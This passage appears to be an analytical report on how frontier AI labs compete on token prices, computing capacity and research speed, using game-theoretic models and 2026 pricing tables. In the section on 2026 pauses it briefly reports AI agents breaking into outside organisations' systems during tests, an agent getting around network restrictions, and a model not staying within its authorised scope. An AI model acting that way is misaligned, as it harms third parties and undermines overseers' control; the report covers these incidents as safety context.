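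In these experiments, the researchers pay players to act as if they cared. Biggeri, Colucci and colleagues (2021) looked for sincere concern instead in *Good deeds, business, and social responsibility in a market experiment*. Students in Florence set a product's price and quality, and higher quality meant a larger donation to a charity the student had chosen. A computer played the buyers. Development studies students, who were more socially minded on average, put more weight on the donation than business students did and often earned less. Yet they did not raise more for charity, because they sold too little.

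However, sincere concern can survive competition. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, sellers could avoid harming third parties by producing at a higher cost, and many still did so when they faced more competitors. Buyers also paid more for harmless products, so the results do not separate the sellers' concern from their interest in profit.

### A direct test

A direct test would use the same race as Fernández Domingos and Han and give one randomly chosen player in each pair a social objective. To create a concern about who wins, the experimenters would donate 100 units to the player's chosen charity if that player won. To create a concern about shared harm, they would set aside 100 units for the charity and cancel the donation if either player suffered a setback. A control group would have no donation. Only half of the rivals would learn about the objective.

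The main outcome is how often the rival plays unsafe. If people escalate, informed rivals should play unsafe more often against a player who wants to win for charity, and less often against one who wants to avoid harm. If they retreat, informed rivals should do the opposite in both cases. Comparing informed and uninformed rivals would show how much the rival's knowledge matters. In another group, a computer program could choose safe or unsafe at random, so that the association between the two players' choices would measure a causal effect. As Potters and Yang note, experimenters can also change the kind of interaction, so they could test the same objective with payoffs that make the choices strategic substitutes.

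Such an experiment would have to be large. If the objective changes the concerned player's unsafe play by 30 points and the rival matches a fifth of that change, each group would need about 250 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rival's 6-point shift. The whole original experiment had roughly 170 pairs. If the rival matches only 7 percent, each group would need about 2,000. Language models would be far cheaper to test and can be given an objective in a sentence of instructions, but each would have to play against a different model instead of a copy of itself.

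## Prices and computing capacity among frontier AI firms

Frontier AI firms sell access to their systems at posted prices, which they can change overnight. They also reserve chips and data centers long before they need them, as in economic models in which firms build capacity first and set prices later. Their behavior could therefore show the response expected under price competition or the one expected under capacity competition.

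Under quantity competition, the rivals of a firm that becomes more aggressive should add less capacity than they otherwise would, while under price competition they should cut prices. In the running example, the rival's price drops in both modes, so price cuts alone can't show which mode applies, and capacity plans and profit margins are more informative.

### Who cut prices, and when

Labs charge by the token, a piece of text. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and cached input, meaning earlier conversation that the model reads again, costs the least.

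In 2024 Anthropic raised the price of its small model while its rivals charged much less. OpenAI launched a small model in July at $0.26 per million tokens, according to the research institute Epoch AI, whose prices blend input and output. Google launched one at $0.07 in October. Later that month Anthropic priced its new small model at $1.60, more than three times as much as the model before it. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model at $0.48 in December, and a month later the French lab Mistral cut the price of its small model to the same level, a third of the 2024 price. Mistral may have been responding to DeepSeek, but it had already halved the price of its large model before DeepSeek's release.

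In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output, about double its previous rate, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). The investor Tunguz (2026) wrote in May that Google's prices were tripling each year, while Anthropic's were flat or falling. Under price competition, the increases at OpenAI and Google should have encouraged Anthropic to charge more, but the prices of its summer models show no sign of that.

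OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their prices from June on. The table follows the dated list in Woolf's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

| Date in 2026 | Company and model | Input / output / cached input, per million tokens | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | Same as GPT-5.5 |
| June 26 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | New small model |
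| June 30 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | Launch price, due to rise later |
| July 24 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | New model |
| July 30 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | Cut by 80% |
| August 10 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | Launch price becomes permanent |
| August 21 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | Cut for three months |
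| September 1 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | Cached input 75% cheaper than for Fable 5 |
| September 3 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 / $1 | New model |
| September 22 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | Half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 22 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | 20% below Opus 5, cached input 60% below |
| September 29 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | Cached input half that of GPT-6 Sol |

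Between July 30 and September 1, OpenAI and Anthropic alternated pricing moves eleven days apart, a pattern Woolf calls tit-for-tat. Two of the moves look most like responses. Anthropic dropped its plan to raise the price of Sonnet 5 after OpenAI cut the price of Luna, and OpenAI set the cached price of GPT-6.1 Sol at 5 percent of its input price a week after Anthropic did the same for Opus 5.5.

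Other moves fit less well. OpenAI and Anthropic announced GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 on the same day, so neither announcement was a response to the other, though each company may have expected the other to cut prices. Anthropic also made cached input much cheaper for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI did not match that cut when it launched Astra two days later.

Woolf probably overestimates how much these cuts saved buyers. He thinks cheaper cached input made Fable 5.1 cost 70 to 75 percent less to use, because he takes cached input to be 96 to 99 percent of spending on coding work. Anthropic puts the saving on typical workloads at about 25 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A 75 percent cut in the price of cached input would save that much if cached input made up a third of the bill, so Woolf's 96 to 99 percent is more likely its share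 of tokens than its share of spending.

By July, Meta and SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models) were also competing on token prices, according to クラウド Watch's *値下げ合戦の裏で「実は割高」に？* (2026), a Japanese column on the price cuts.

### Why one model became 80 percent cheaper

On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent and the price of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20 percent. It left the price of Sol, the strongest of the three, unchanged. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI attributes the cuts to improvements in how it builds and runs its models. It quantifies two of them, a 20 percent lower cost of serving and 15 percent more efficient token generation. Together these would lower the cost of a token by about 30 percent, or less if they overlap. Luna may have gained more from other improvements, but lower costs alone don't explain why Sol's price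 stayed the same.

Competition explains the pattern better. Luna's closest competitors were cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) names these models as a source of pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also published a chart comparing models by quality and cost per task, and Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at its old price.

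DeepSeek did not follow OpenAI's price cuts. It charged $0.14 for input to V4 Flash in April and $0.15 for input to V4.1 Flash in October, although OpenAI's newest Luna cost $0.10 by then. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept its price when it upgraded the model on October 17. DeepSeek was under little pressure to cut. In the week of October 5 to 11, it received 24.5 percent of requests on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, while OpenAI received 18.6 percent. An upgrade at the same price also gives buyers more for their money, so DeepSeek may have been competing on quality instead.

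Buyers switch between labs. Among about 120,000 companies that use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools through OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. One founder who moved toward OpenAI cited cost and not wanting to depend on a single supplier. The companies are mostly young technology firms, which probably switch more readily than others.

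### How much prices would have fallen anyway

The price of a given level of ability falls quickly even without a price war. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI's estimates range from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 each year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

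A price that falls by a factor of five to ten a year falls by 33 to 44 percent in three months. OpenAI's Sol models beat that trend between June 26 and September 29, when their price fell by 60 percent for input, 67 percent for output and 80 percent for cached input, while the models improved. But Woolf cites the average price of a token on a service run by the software company Vercel, which fell by 57 percent from April to October, within the 55 to 68 percent that the trend would have produced. The comparison is rough, since customers were also moving to better models.

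Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the falling prices to a more competitive market and to gains in efficiency. Because the trend partly reflects competition, subtracting it from the summer's cuts doesn't isolate the labs' responses to each other.

Margins can help separate the two. The next table uses the price example with γ = 0.5 and profit-maximizing firms. Each firm's cost starts at 0.30 per unit, and a better way of running models then halves it, either for firm 1 only or for both firms.

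| | Price of firm 1 | Price of firm 2 | Share of firm 2's price left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms have a cost of 0.30 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 44% |
| Only firm 1's cost falls to 0.15 | 0.453 | 0.513 | 42% |
| Both firms' costs fall to 0.15 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 65% |

Firm 2 lowers its price in both cases. If it is only responding to firm 1, it cuts its price by a quarter as much as firm 1 does, and its margin shrinks. If its own costs have also fallen, the two prices fall together and its margin grows.

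Anthropic's accounts look more like the last row. The share of its revenue left after the cost of serving customers rose from 12 percent in the first half of 2025 to 85 percent in the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic also told investors that it made its September price cuts "while preserving our margins". A shortage could also explain the high margins, since Anthropic reports that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. The half-year figures end in June, before most of the cuts, so they don't show whether the price war reduced margins afterward.

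During a shortage of computing capacity, a firm that already sells all it can produce gains nothing from a lower price. But Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5, so Anthropic can serve more customers with the same chips and has to find buyers for the extra output. It can therefore charge less per token without necessarily earning less per chip. Quantity competition would produce the same result.

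### Capital spending rises at every company

A few large technology companies build most of the data centers that AI companies use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much four of them plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

| Planned spending for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
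| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

All four raised their plans between January and July. Only Microsoft later reduced its plans, which it attributed to late deliveries of capacity from other firms. In the third quarter the four spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, intends to increase its spending significantly again in 2027, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI*.

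Demand was also growing. In the same quarter, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose by 48 percent. The apparent escalation, which is the opposite of what quantity competition predicts, may therefore reflect growing demand.

The earlier capacity example, with a cost of 0.4 per unit, shows how growing demand can hide a retreat. Suppose demand grows so that the price changes from 1 − Q to 1.3 − Q. Firm 1 either cares only about profit or also puts a weight of 1/3 on consumer surplus.

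| | Capacity of firm 1 | Capacity of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old demand, no concern | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Higher demand, no concern | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Higher demand, firm 1 concerned | 0.450 | 0.225 |

If demand grows and firm 1 becomes concerned at the same time, firm 1 expands from 0.200 to 0.450 and firm 2 from 0.200 to 0.225. Firm 2 would have built 0.300 without firm 1's concern, so it has cut its plan by a quarter, but to an outsider who sees only the expansion it seems to be escalating. The spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are consistent with retreat, escalation or no response.

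### What one firm's purchase leaves for others

Shortages can make a rival build less even if it would like to build more. If chip makers sell everything they can produce, each chip that one company buys leaves one fewer for the rest, whereas in the quantity example the rival cuts only half a unit for each unit the first firm adds. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from about six in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Memory chips have become scarcer, or at least more expensive, relative to the rest of the hardware. Their share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

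Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier models. A lab that wants more can therefore outbid companies that use chips for something else, and those companies may lose chips before rival labs do.

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI shows more directly how one lab's purchase leaves less for another. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceXAI can't use the rented chips to train or run Grok. Choosing rent over more capacity for its own models resembles a retreat, but the rent could also pay for new data centers. In the capacity models, a firm can use its plant only for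 its own output, so they don't cover a firm that builds aggressively and then leases the capacity to a competitor.

Lenders may force some companies to cut back. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports that Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in late October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for builders without substantial other revenue. Musk competes with some of these builders, so he isn't neutral. Oracle's shares rose by almost 11 percent after it announced that it would limit outside financing. Meta, by contrast, is selling stock to keep building. If the largest companies' spending makes loans scarcer for weaker ones, the weaker companies cut back for a reason that isn't in the quantity model.

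### Anthropic held back, then expanded

In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless financial risks, and in February he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. Kim reports both remarks in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* and takes the first to refer to OpenAI. At that point the two companies behaved roughly as quantity competition predicts, with OpenAI expanding and Anthropic holding back. But Amodei held back because of financial risk, not to make room for a rival or protect the public.

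The restraint hurt Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when high demand for its coding tool caused frequent outages and OpenAI presented its larger computing capacity to investors as an advantage. Anthropic then signed much larger contracts. Epoch AI puts its spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

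Anthropic's expansion could be escalation, since it came after its rival's, but a company with no rivals would also have expanded in Anthropic's position. Anthropic had customers it could not serve, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier.

Estimates of Anthropic's total computing plans vary with what they include. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, while Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion. Reuters estimated that Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of the total even if it doesn't use the capacity. The contracts are therefore hard to reverse, and rivals know roughly how large they are, although Anthropic blacked out the total in its public filing.

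A contract for computing is weaker evidence of future sales than a factory is, because the buyer can also use the chips for research. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its computing budget on serving customers and at least 66 percent on training, research and internal use. If a cheaper rival takes its customers, Anthropic can move chips from serving to research. It would then compete less in the product market and move faster in the race. Rivals who see the contracts can expect Anthropic to compete hard in the product market or the race, but can't tell which.

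Large commitments to buy computing capacity could also lead to more price cuts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must still pay for the compute it has committed to buy. If the new capacity becomes available before there is enough demand for it, the labs will have idle chips and a reason to undercut each other. Anthropic warns investors that its margins may shrink.

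### Telling a common cause from a response

Measuring how firms respond to a rival's capacity requires an event that changes one firm's capacity for reasons that don't affect the others, such as a delayed grid connection, a construction failure, or a fire at a chip plant that supplies only that firm. If the other firms then planned more capacity, capacities would be strategic substitutes, and if they planned less, capacities would be strategic complements.

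Microsoft's late deliveries come close to a test of how rivals respond when one firm cuts back. In the same round of announcements, Meta raised the low end of its spending plan by $5 billion, and Amazon and Google left theirs unchanged. But Microsoft's reduction was only about 3 percent of its plan, the companies reported within days of each other, and the delay may have come from a shortage that affected all of them.

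A study of how firms respond to rivals' capacity plans would have to allow for construction time. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Epoch AI estimates that a very large data center takes about two years to build. A firm's response in 2026 would mostly add computing power in 2027 or 2028, so orders and leases are a better guide to such responses than the data centers in operation today.

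Prices are easier to study than computing capacity because they change within weeks. A firm responding to a rival's price cut should respond most strongly on the products most similar to the one whose price fell. OpenAI cut Luna's price far more than the prices of its stronger models, which fits a response to cheap Chinese competitors. But in Woolf's list, Anthropic's next moves after the Luna cut concerned its mid-range Sonnet and its largest model, Fable, which competed less directly with Luna. Monthly margins for each model would show whether Anthropic gave up profit to make those moves. Internal pricing documents would be better evidence, and a court case or a regulator's investigation could make them public.

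### Where a company's mission shows

OpenAI presented the July cuts as serving its mission to make sure AGI benefits everyone. A firm that cares about buyers charges less, but so does a profit-maximizing firm that competes with DeepSeek. OpenAI cut prices most where competition was strongest. Concern for buyers in general would also have been a reason to cut Sol's price, which OpenAI did temporarily three weeks later.

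Free access is another way to serve people who would not pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most $640 million on free access in the first half of 2026. That is about 7 percent of its computing costs and 4 percent of its revenue, compared with 10 percent of revenue a year earlier. Anthropic lacks the capacity to serve all its paying customers, so free use takes up capacity it could sell. But free users may pay later, so a company interested only in profit would also offer some free access.

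Restricting a model is easier to connect with concern about shared harm, because it reduces sales immediately. Anthropic limits some uses through guardrails and through programs that reserve certain abilities for trusted customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, some users objected to the guardrails, and over the following months OpenAI gained customers and lowered its prices. A price-setting rival would normally raise its price when a competitor restrains itself, so either other pressures on OpenAI were stronger or the guardrails were too minor to affect its prices.

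The guardrails do not fully explain why customers moved. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* also attributes Anthropic's difficult third quarter to Fable's handling of customers' data, disappointment with several Opus models and the strength of Astra. Comparing customers whose work the guardrails blocked, such as security researchers, with customers who never encountered them would give a better estimate of how many left because of the guardrails. If both groups moved to OpenAI at the same rate, they moved because of price or quality.

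## The lead in AI capability and rivals' responses to restraint

A lab that slows down gives up the most if the first lab to reach a given level of capability keeps its advantage permanently. It loses much less from a delay of a few weeks if the lead would soon pass to another lab anyway. How long a lead lasts therefore matters both to a lab considering restraint and to the rivals watching it.

### How long labs keep the lead

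Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, just over three months. The lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

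In some of these changes, a lab may have overtaken its own earlier model. Globaia, which charts the index on its website, counts 12 changes between labs since GPT-4, though its scores do not match Epoch's. By either count, a lab that takes the lead can expect to lose it within months.

The lead in AI capability changes hands quickly within a small group of labs, and labs outside that group are not far behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, long enough for the lead to change about twice. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag depends on what the test measures, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but also warns that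 faulty hosting by outside companies may make open models look worse in private tests. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and American labs have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

Revenue hasn't gone to a single winner either, so a lab a few months behind the leader can evidently still sell its models. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. Google's cloud business was also growing fast, and OpenAI was winning customers from Anthropic. According to the same paper, two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

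None of this rules out a winner-take-all race, because the lead also changes in a patent race before anyone gets the patent. In Harris and Vickers's model, firms work hardest when they are level, so one would expect the lead to change often halfway through a close race. The changes in the AI lead so far show that no lead has yet been decisive, but a later breakthrough could be.

Gan treats winner-take-all as a matter of degree. In the baseline, three labs that finish together each have a 33 percent chance of the commercial prize. A lab that finishes seven weeks ahead of two level rivals has a 36 percent chance, and one that finishes a year ahead has a 55 percent chance.

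### Whether automated research could make a lead last

Many people in the industry worry about a breakthrough that would let AI do AI research. The first lab to achieve it could use it to build a better system before its rivals caught up, and then repeat the process. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories fear that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the systems. They say competition presses each company and country not to slow down alone, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development.

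Gan's equations can be used to calculate how such acceleration changes a lead. In them, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning. Suppose one lab enters that period a month before an equally equipped rival. When the rival enters, the leader has covered about 1 percent of the distance. When the leader finishes, the rival has covered 89 percent, so the gap in capability has grown about ninefold. Yet the rival finishes only 11 days after the leader, because computing power grew in the month before the rival entered, which let it cover the early stretch faster.

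Automated research can therefore widen a lead measured in capability while shortening it measured in time. Whether the lead lasts depends on what the leader can do in those 11 days and on whether its early success brings it more computing power than its rival has. Gan's model leaves out both factors.

The evidence so far is weak in both directions. The open-weight lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's reports at the time, as one would expect if the leaders were starting to pull away. But that lag measures the gap between leaders and followers, not the gaps among the leaders. In the other direction, o1 introduced a new way of training models to reason at length before they answer, but it lost the lead after about three months. No lab had automated its research by then, so the case is little evidence about a lab that has.

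### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they are competing for

OpenAI's Charter states its mission as making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes two passages from the Charter that bear on how hard OpenAI should compete. OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this outcome. It also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

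A lab that means this counts a suitable rival's win as a success, and the firm that took that view in the patent race example competed less aggressively. But OpenAI decides which rivals are suitable. If it thinks none are suitable, it has the same reason to hurry as the firm that feared its rival's win.

OpenAI's leaders have also explained why they would not stop. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be difficult and risky, because it gets cheaper to build every year and more groups are working on it. They added that even a global surveillance regime might fail to prevent it. Tan's model rests on a similar belief, that waiting does nothing to prevent a disaster.

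Anthropic's statement of purpose, which Felstead also quotes, commits it to building reliable systems and studying AI's risks. Neither aim explains why Anthropic should be at the frontier. Amodei gave a fuller explanation in an essay dated November 30, 2026. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes it at length and describes the strategy, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Anthropic wants to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to spread them through the industry.

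Amodei describes how this works in hiring. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice only to fit in, which would give the other companies a false impression of its importance.

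Zvi's larger objection is that Anthropic has to race to superintelligence to be worth copying, which makes its rivals race too. That is a bad tradeoff if the practices it spreads are still inadequate, as Zvi thinks they are. He also points out that a lab can race to the top from second place, and that Amodei admits this. If so, falling a few weeks behind would do very little harm to Anthropic's mission. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission, but Zvi thinks it has done so only sometimes.

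### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would not pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old promise did not depend on what rivals did. The new position is closer to the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm waits when it is ahead and races when it is behind. In the model, however, even a small lead is reason enough to wait, while the new position requires a significant one. The median top model keeps its place for seven weeks, so significant leads may be very rare, in which case pauses would be too.

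During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the same period (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

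Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. Drivers lose little by slowing down under the flag because it binds everyone. Siegler noted the comparison's main flaw, which is that the labs had no formal agreement.

These pauses are weak evidence that one lab's restraint leads another to hold back. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations' systems during tests, so both labs had reasons of their own to stop. A lab can also restrain itself in the capability race while competing harder for customers. On August 21, three days after it announced the training pause, OpenAI cut the price of its strongest model at the time.

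On September 12 Amodei called on the industry to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

Anthropic committed to only one of the steps Amodei proposed, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). But three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed a model of its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch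 Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

A lab gives up little by endorsing a common slowdown, and the endorsement doesn't reveal its motives. In Gan's baseline, each lab would more than triple its value if all of them slowed down together, so even a lab that cared only about profit would endorse one. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

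Later that month OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got around its network restrictions, and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026), but released the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a week earlier, too early to be a response to the shelving.

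The clearest case of a lab slowing its own research came on November 30, when Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had caused it and Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety for the next generation. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. It continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it.

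Six weeks is almost as long as the median model stays on top, so the delay could make Anthropic miss a turn in the lead. It would have much less effect on Anthropic's chance of winning a lasting prize. In Gan's contest, a lab that finishes six weeks after two otherwise equal rivals has a 31 percent chance of winning instead of 33 percent.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. These would limit the final level of ability rather than the speed of reaching it, so OpenAI could support them without delaying anything in 2026. Amodei no longer counts on rivals to follow. According to UA.News, he wants federal law to require risk assessments before each training run, outside testing, and evaluators inside the labs, because he thinks only a law can achieve widespread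 compliance.

### Rivals copy safeguards more readily than speed

OpenAI immediately matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, but neither company is known to have delayed a model because the other had. This difference is consistent with the race models, because a lab gives up some money and privacy by hosting an evaluator but loses a share of the prize by slowing its research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, follows the same pattern. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord has no penalties and no provisions on how fast the labs develop AI.

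Gan therefore expects the accord not to slow the race. The audits could still lower the risk by making safety research more productive. If the labs learned a quarter more from safety research each month and their speed did not change, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In Gan's model, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

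The signatories left open whether the four steps should become law. Gan notes that a law would make the steps binding but still let each lab choose its speed. The model shows that the accord doesn't remove the incentive to race, but it doesn't show that the accord is useless, because it doesn't cover how well the controls work.

Antitrust law may be another reason labs agree on safeguards first. Felstead lists forms of cooperation that range from testing each other's models to an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. A joint slowdown looks more like a cartel that restricts output, and Felstead thinks the possibility of a lawsuit can deter labs even if they would win. Gan argues that regulators should distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be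 harmless.

Nobody outside the labs can yet measure whether labs speed up or slow down in response to each other. Release dates are a poor guide, because a model released after a rival's pause may have started training months before it. The share of computing power that each lab devotes to research, reported monthly, would be a much better guide. With those figures, embedded evaluators could distinguish a lab that slowed down in response to a rival from one that slowed down because of its own problems.

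### How one firm's mission can spread

Albuquerque and Cabral (2022), in *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, ask when a firm's public mission leads its rival to adopt the same one. In their model, two profit-seeking owners first decide whether to adopt a mission that puts a value θ on using a clean technology. Each sees the other's decision, and the firms then choose a technology and compete in quantities.

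The clean technology is cheap if both firms use it, for example because each learns from the other's experience. A firm that uses it alone has such high costs that it sells nothing. The table shows a firm's profit, excluding the value of the mission, for one set of costs from Albuquerque and Cabral.

| | Rival keeps the old technology | Rival adopts the clean technology |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the old technology | 0.056 | 0.125 |
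| Firm adopts the clean technology | 0 | 0.083 |

Two profit-maximizing firms both keep the old technology, although they would earn more if both switched to the clean one. Now suppose one firm has a mission that makes the clean technology worth an extra 0.05 to it. That firm will do whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps the old technology, the firm gets 0.05 from switching and 0.056 from not switching, so it doesn't switch. If the rival switches, the firm gets 0.133 from switching and 0.125 from not switching, so it switches too.

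If only one firm has the mission, the other keeps the old technology whatever happens, so the firm with the mission keeps it too. If both have the mission, they can both switch and earn 0.083 each, though they may also both keep the old technology if each expects the other to. Albuquerque and Cabral's solution is for one firm to announce its mission first. Its rival then sees that it can earn 0.083 only by adopting the mission too, and does so purely for profit. The leader risks nothing, because it keeps the old technology until the rival follows.

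In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model, where the firms also compete in quantities, a firm adopts less social concern when its rival adopts more, whereas here a firm adopts a mission because its rival has one. The shared benefit of the clean technology causes this difference.

A second version of the model replaces the technology with wages, and buyers judge the whole industry by its worst employer. Each firm pays a wage of either 0.2 or 0.3. Both firms earn 0.0163 if both pay the higher wage and 0.0142 if both pay the lower one. A firm that pays less than its rival earns 0.0180. A mission that values higher wages can again spread from one firm to the other. In a third version, a supplier and its customer invest against disruptions. A modest mission is profitable for each firm whatever the other does, so neither has to go first.

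### Whether AI labs meet the conditions

In the technology example, a mission spreads only if it is strong enough to outweigh the 0.042 a firm would gain by exploiting a rival that has switched, but too weak to outweigh the 0.056 the firm would lose by switching alone. A strength of 0.05 meets both conditions. If the gain were larger than the loss, no strength would meet both.

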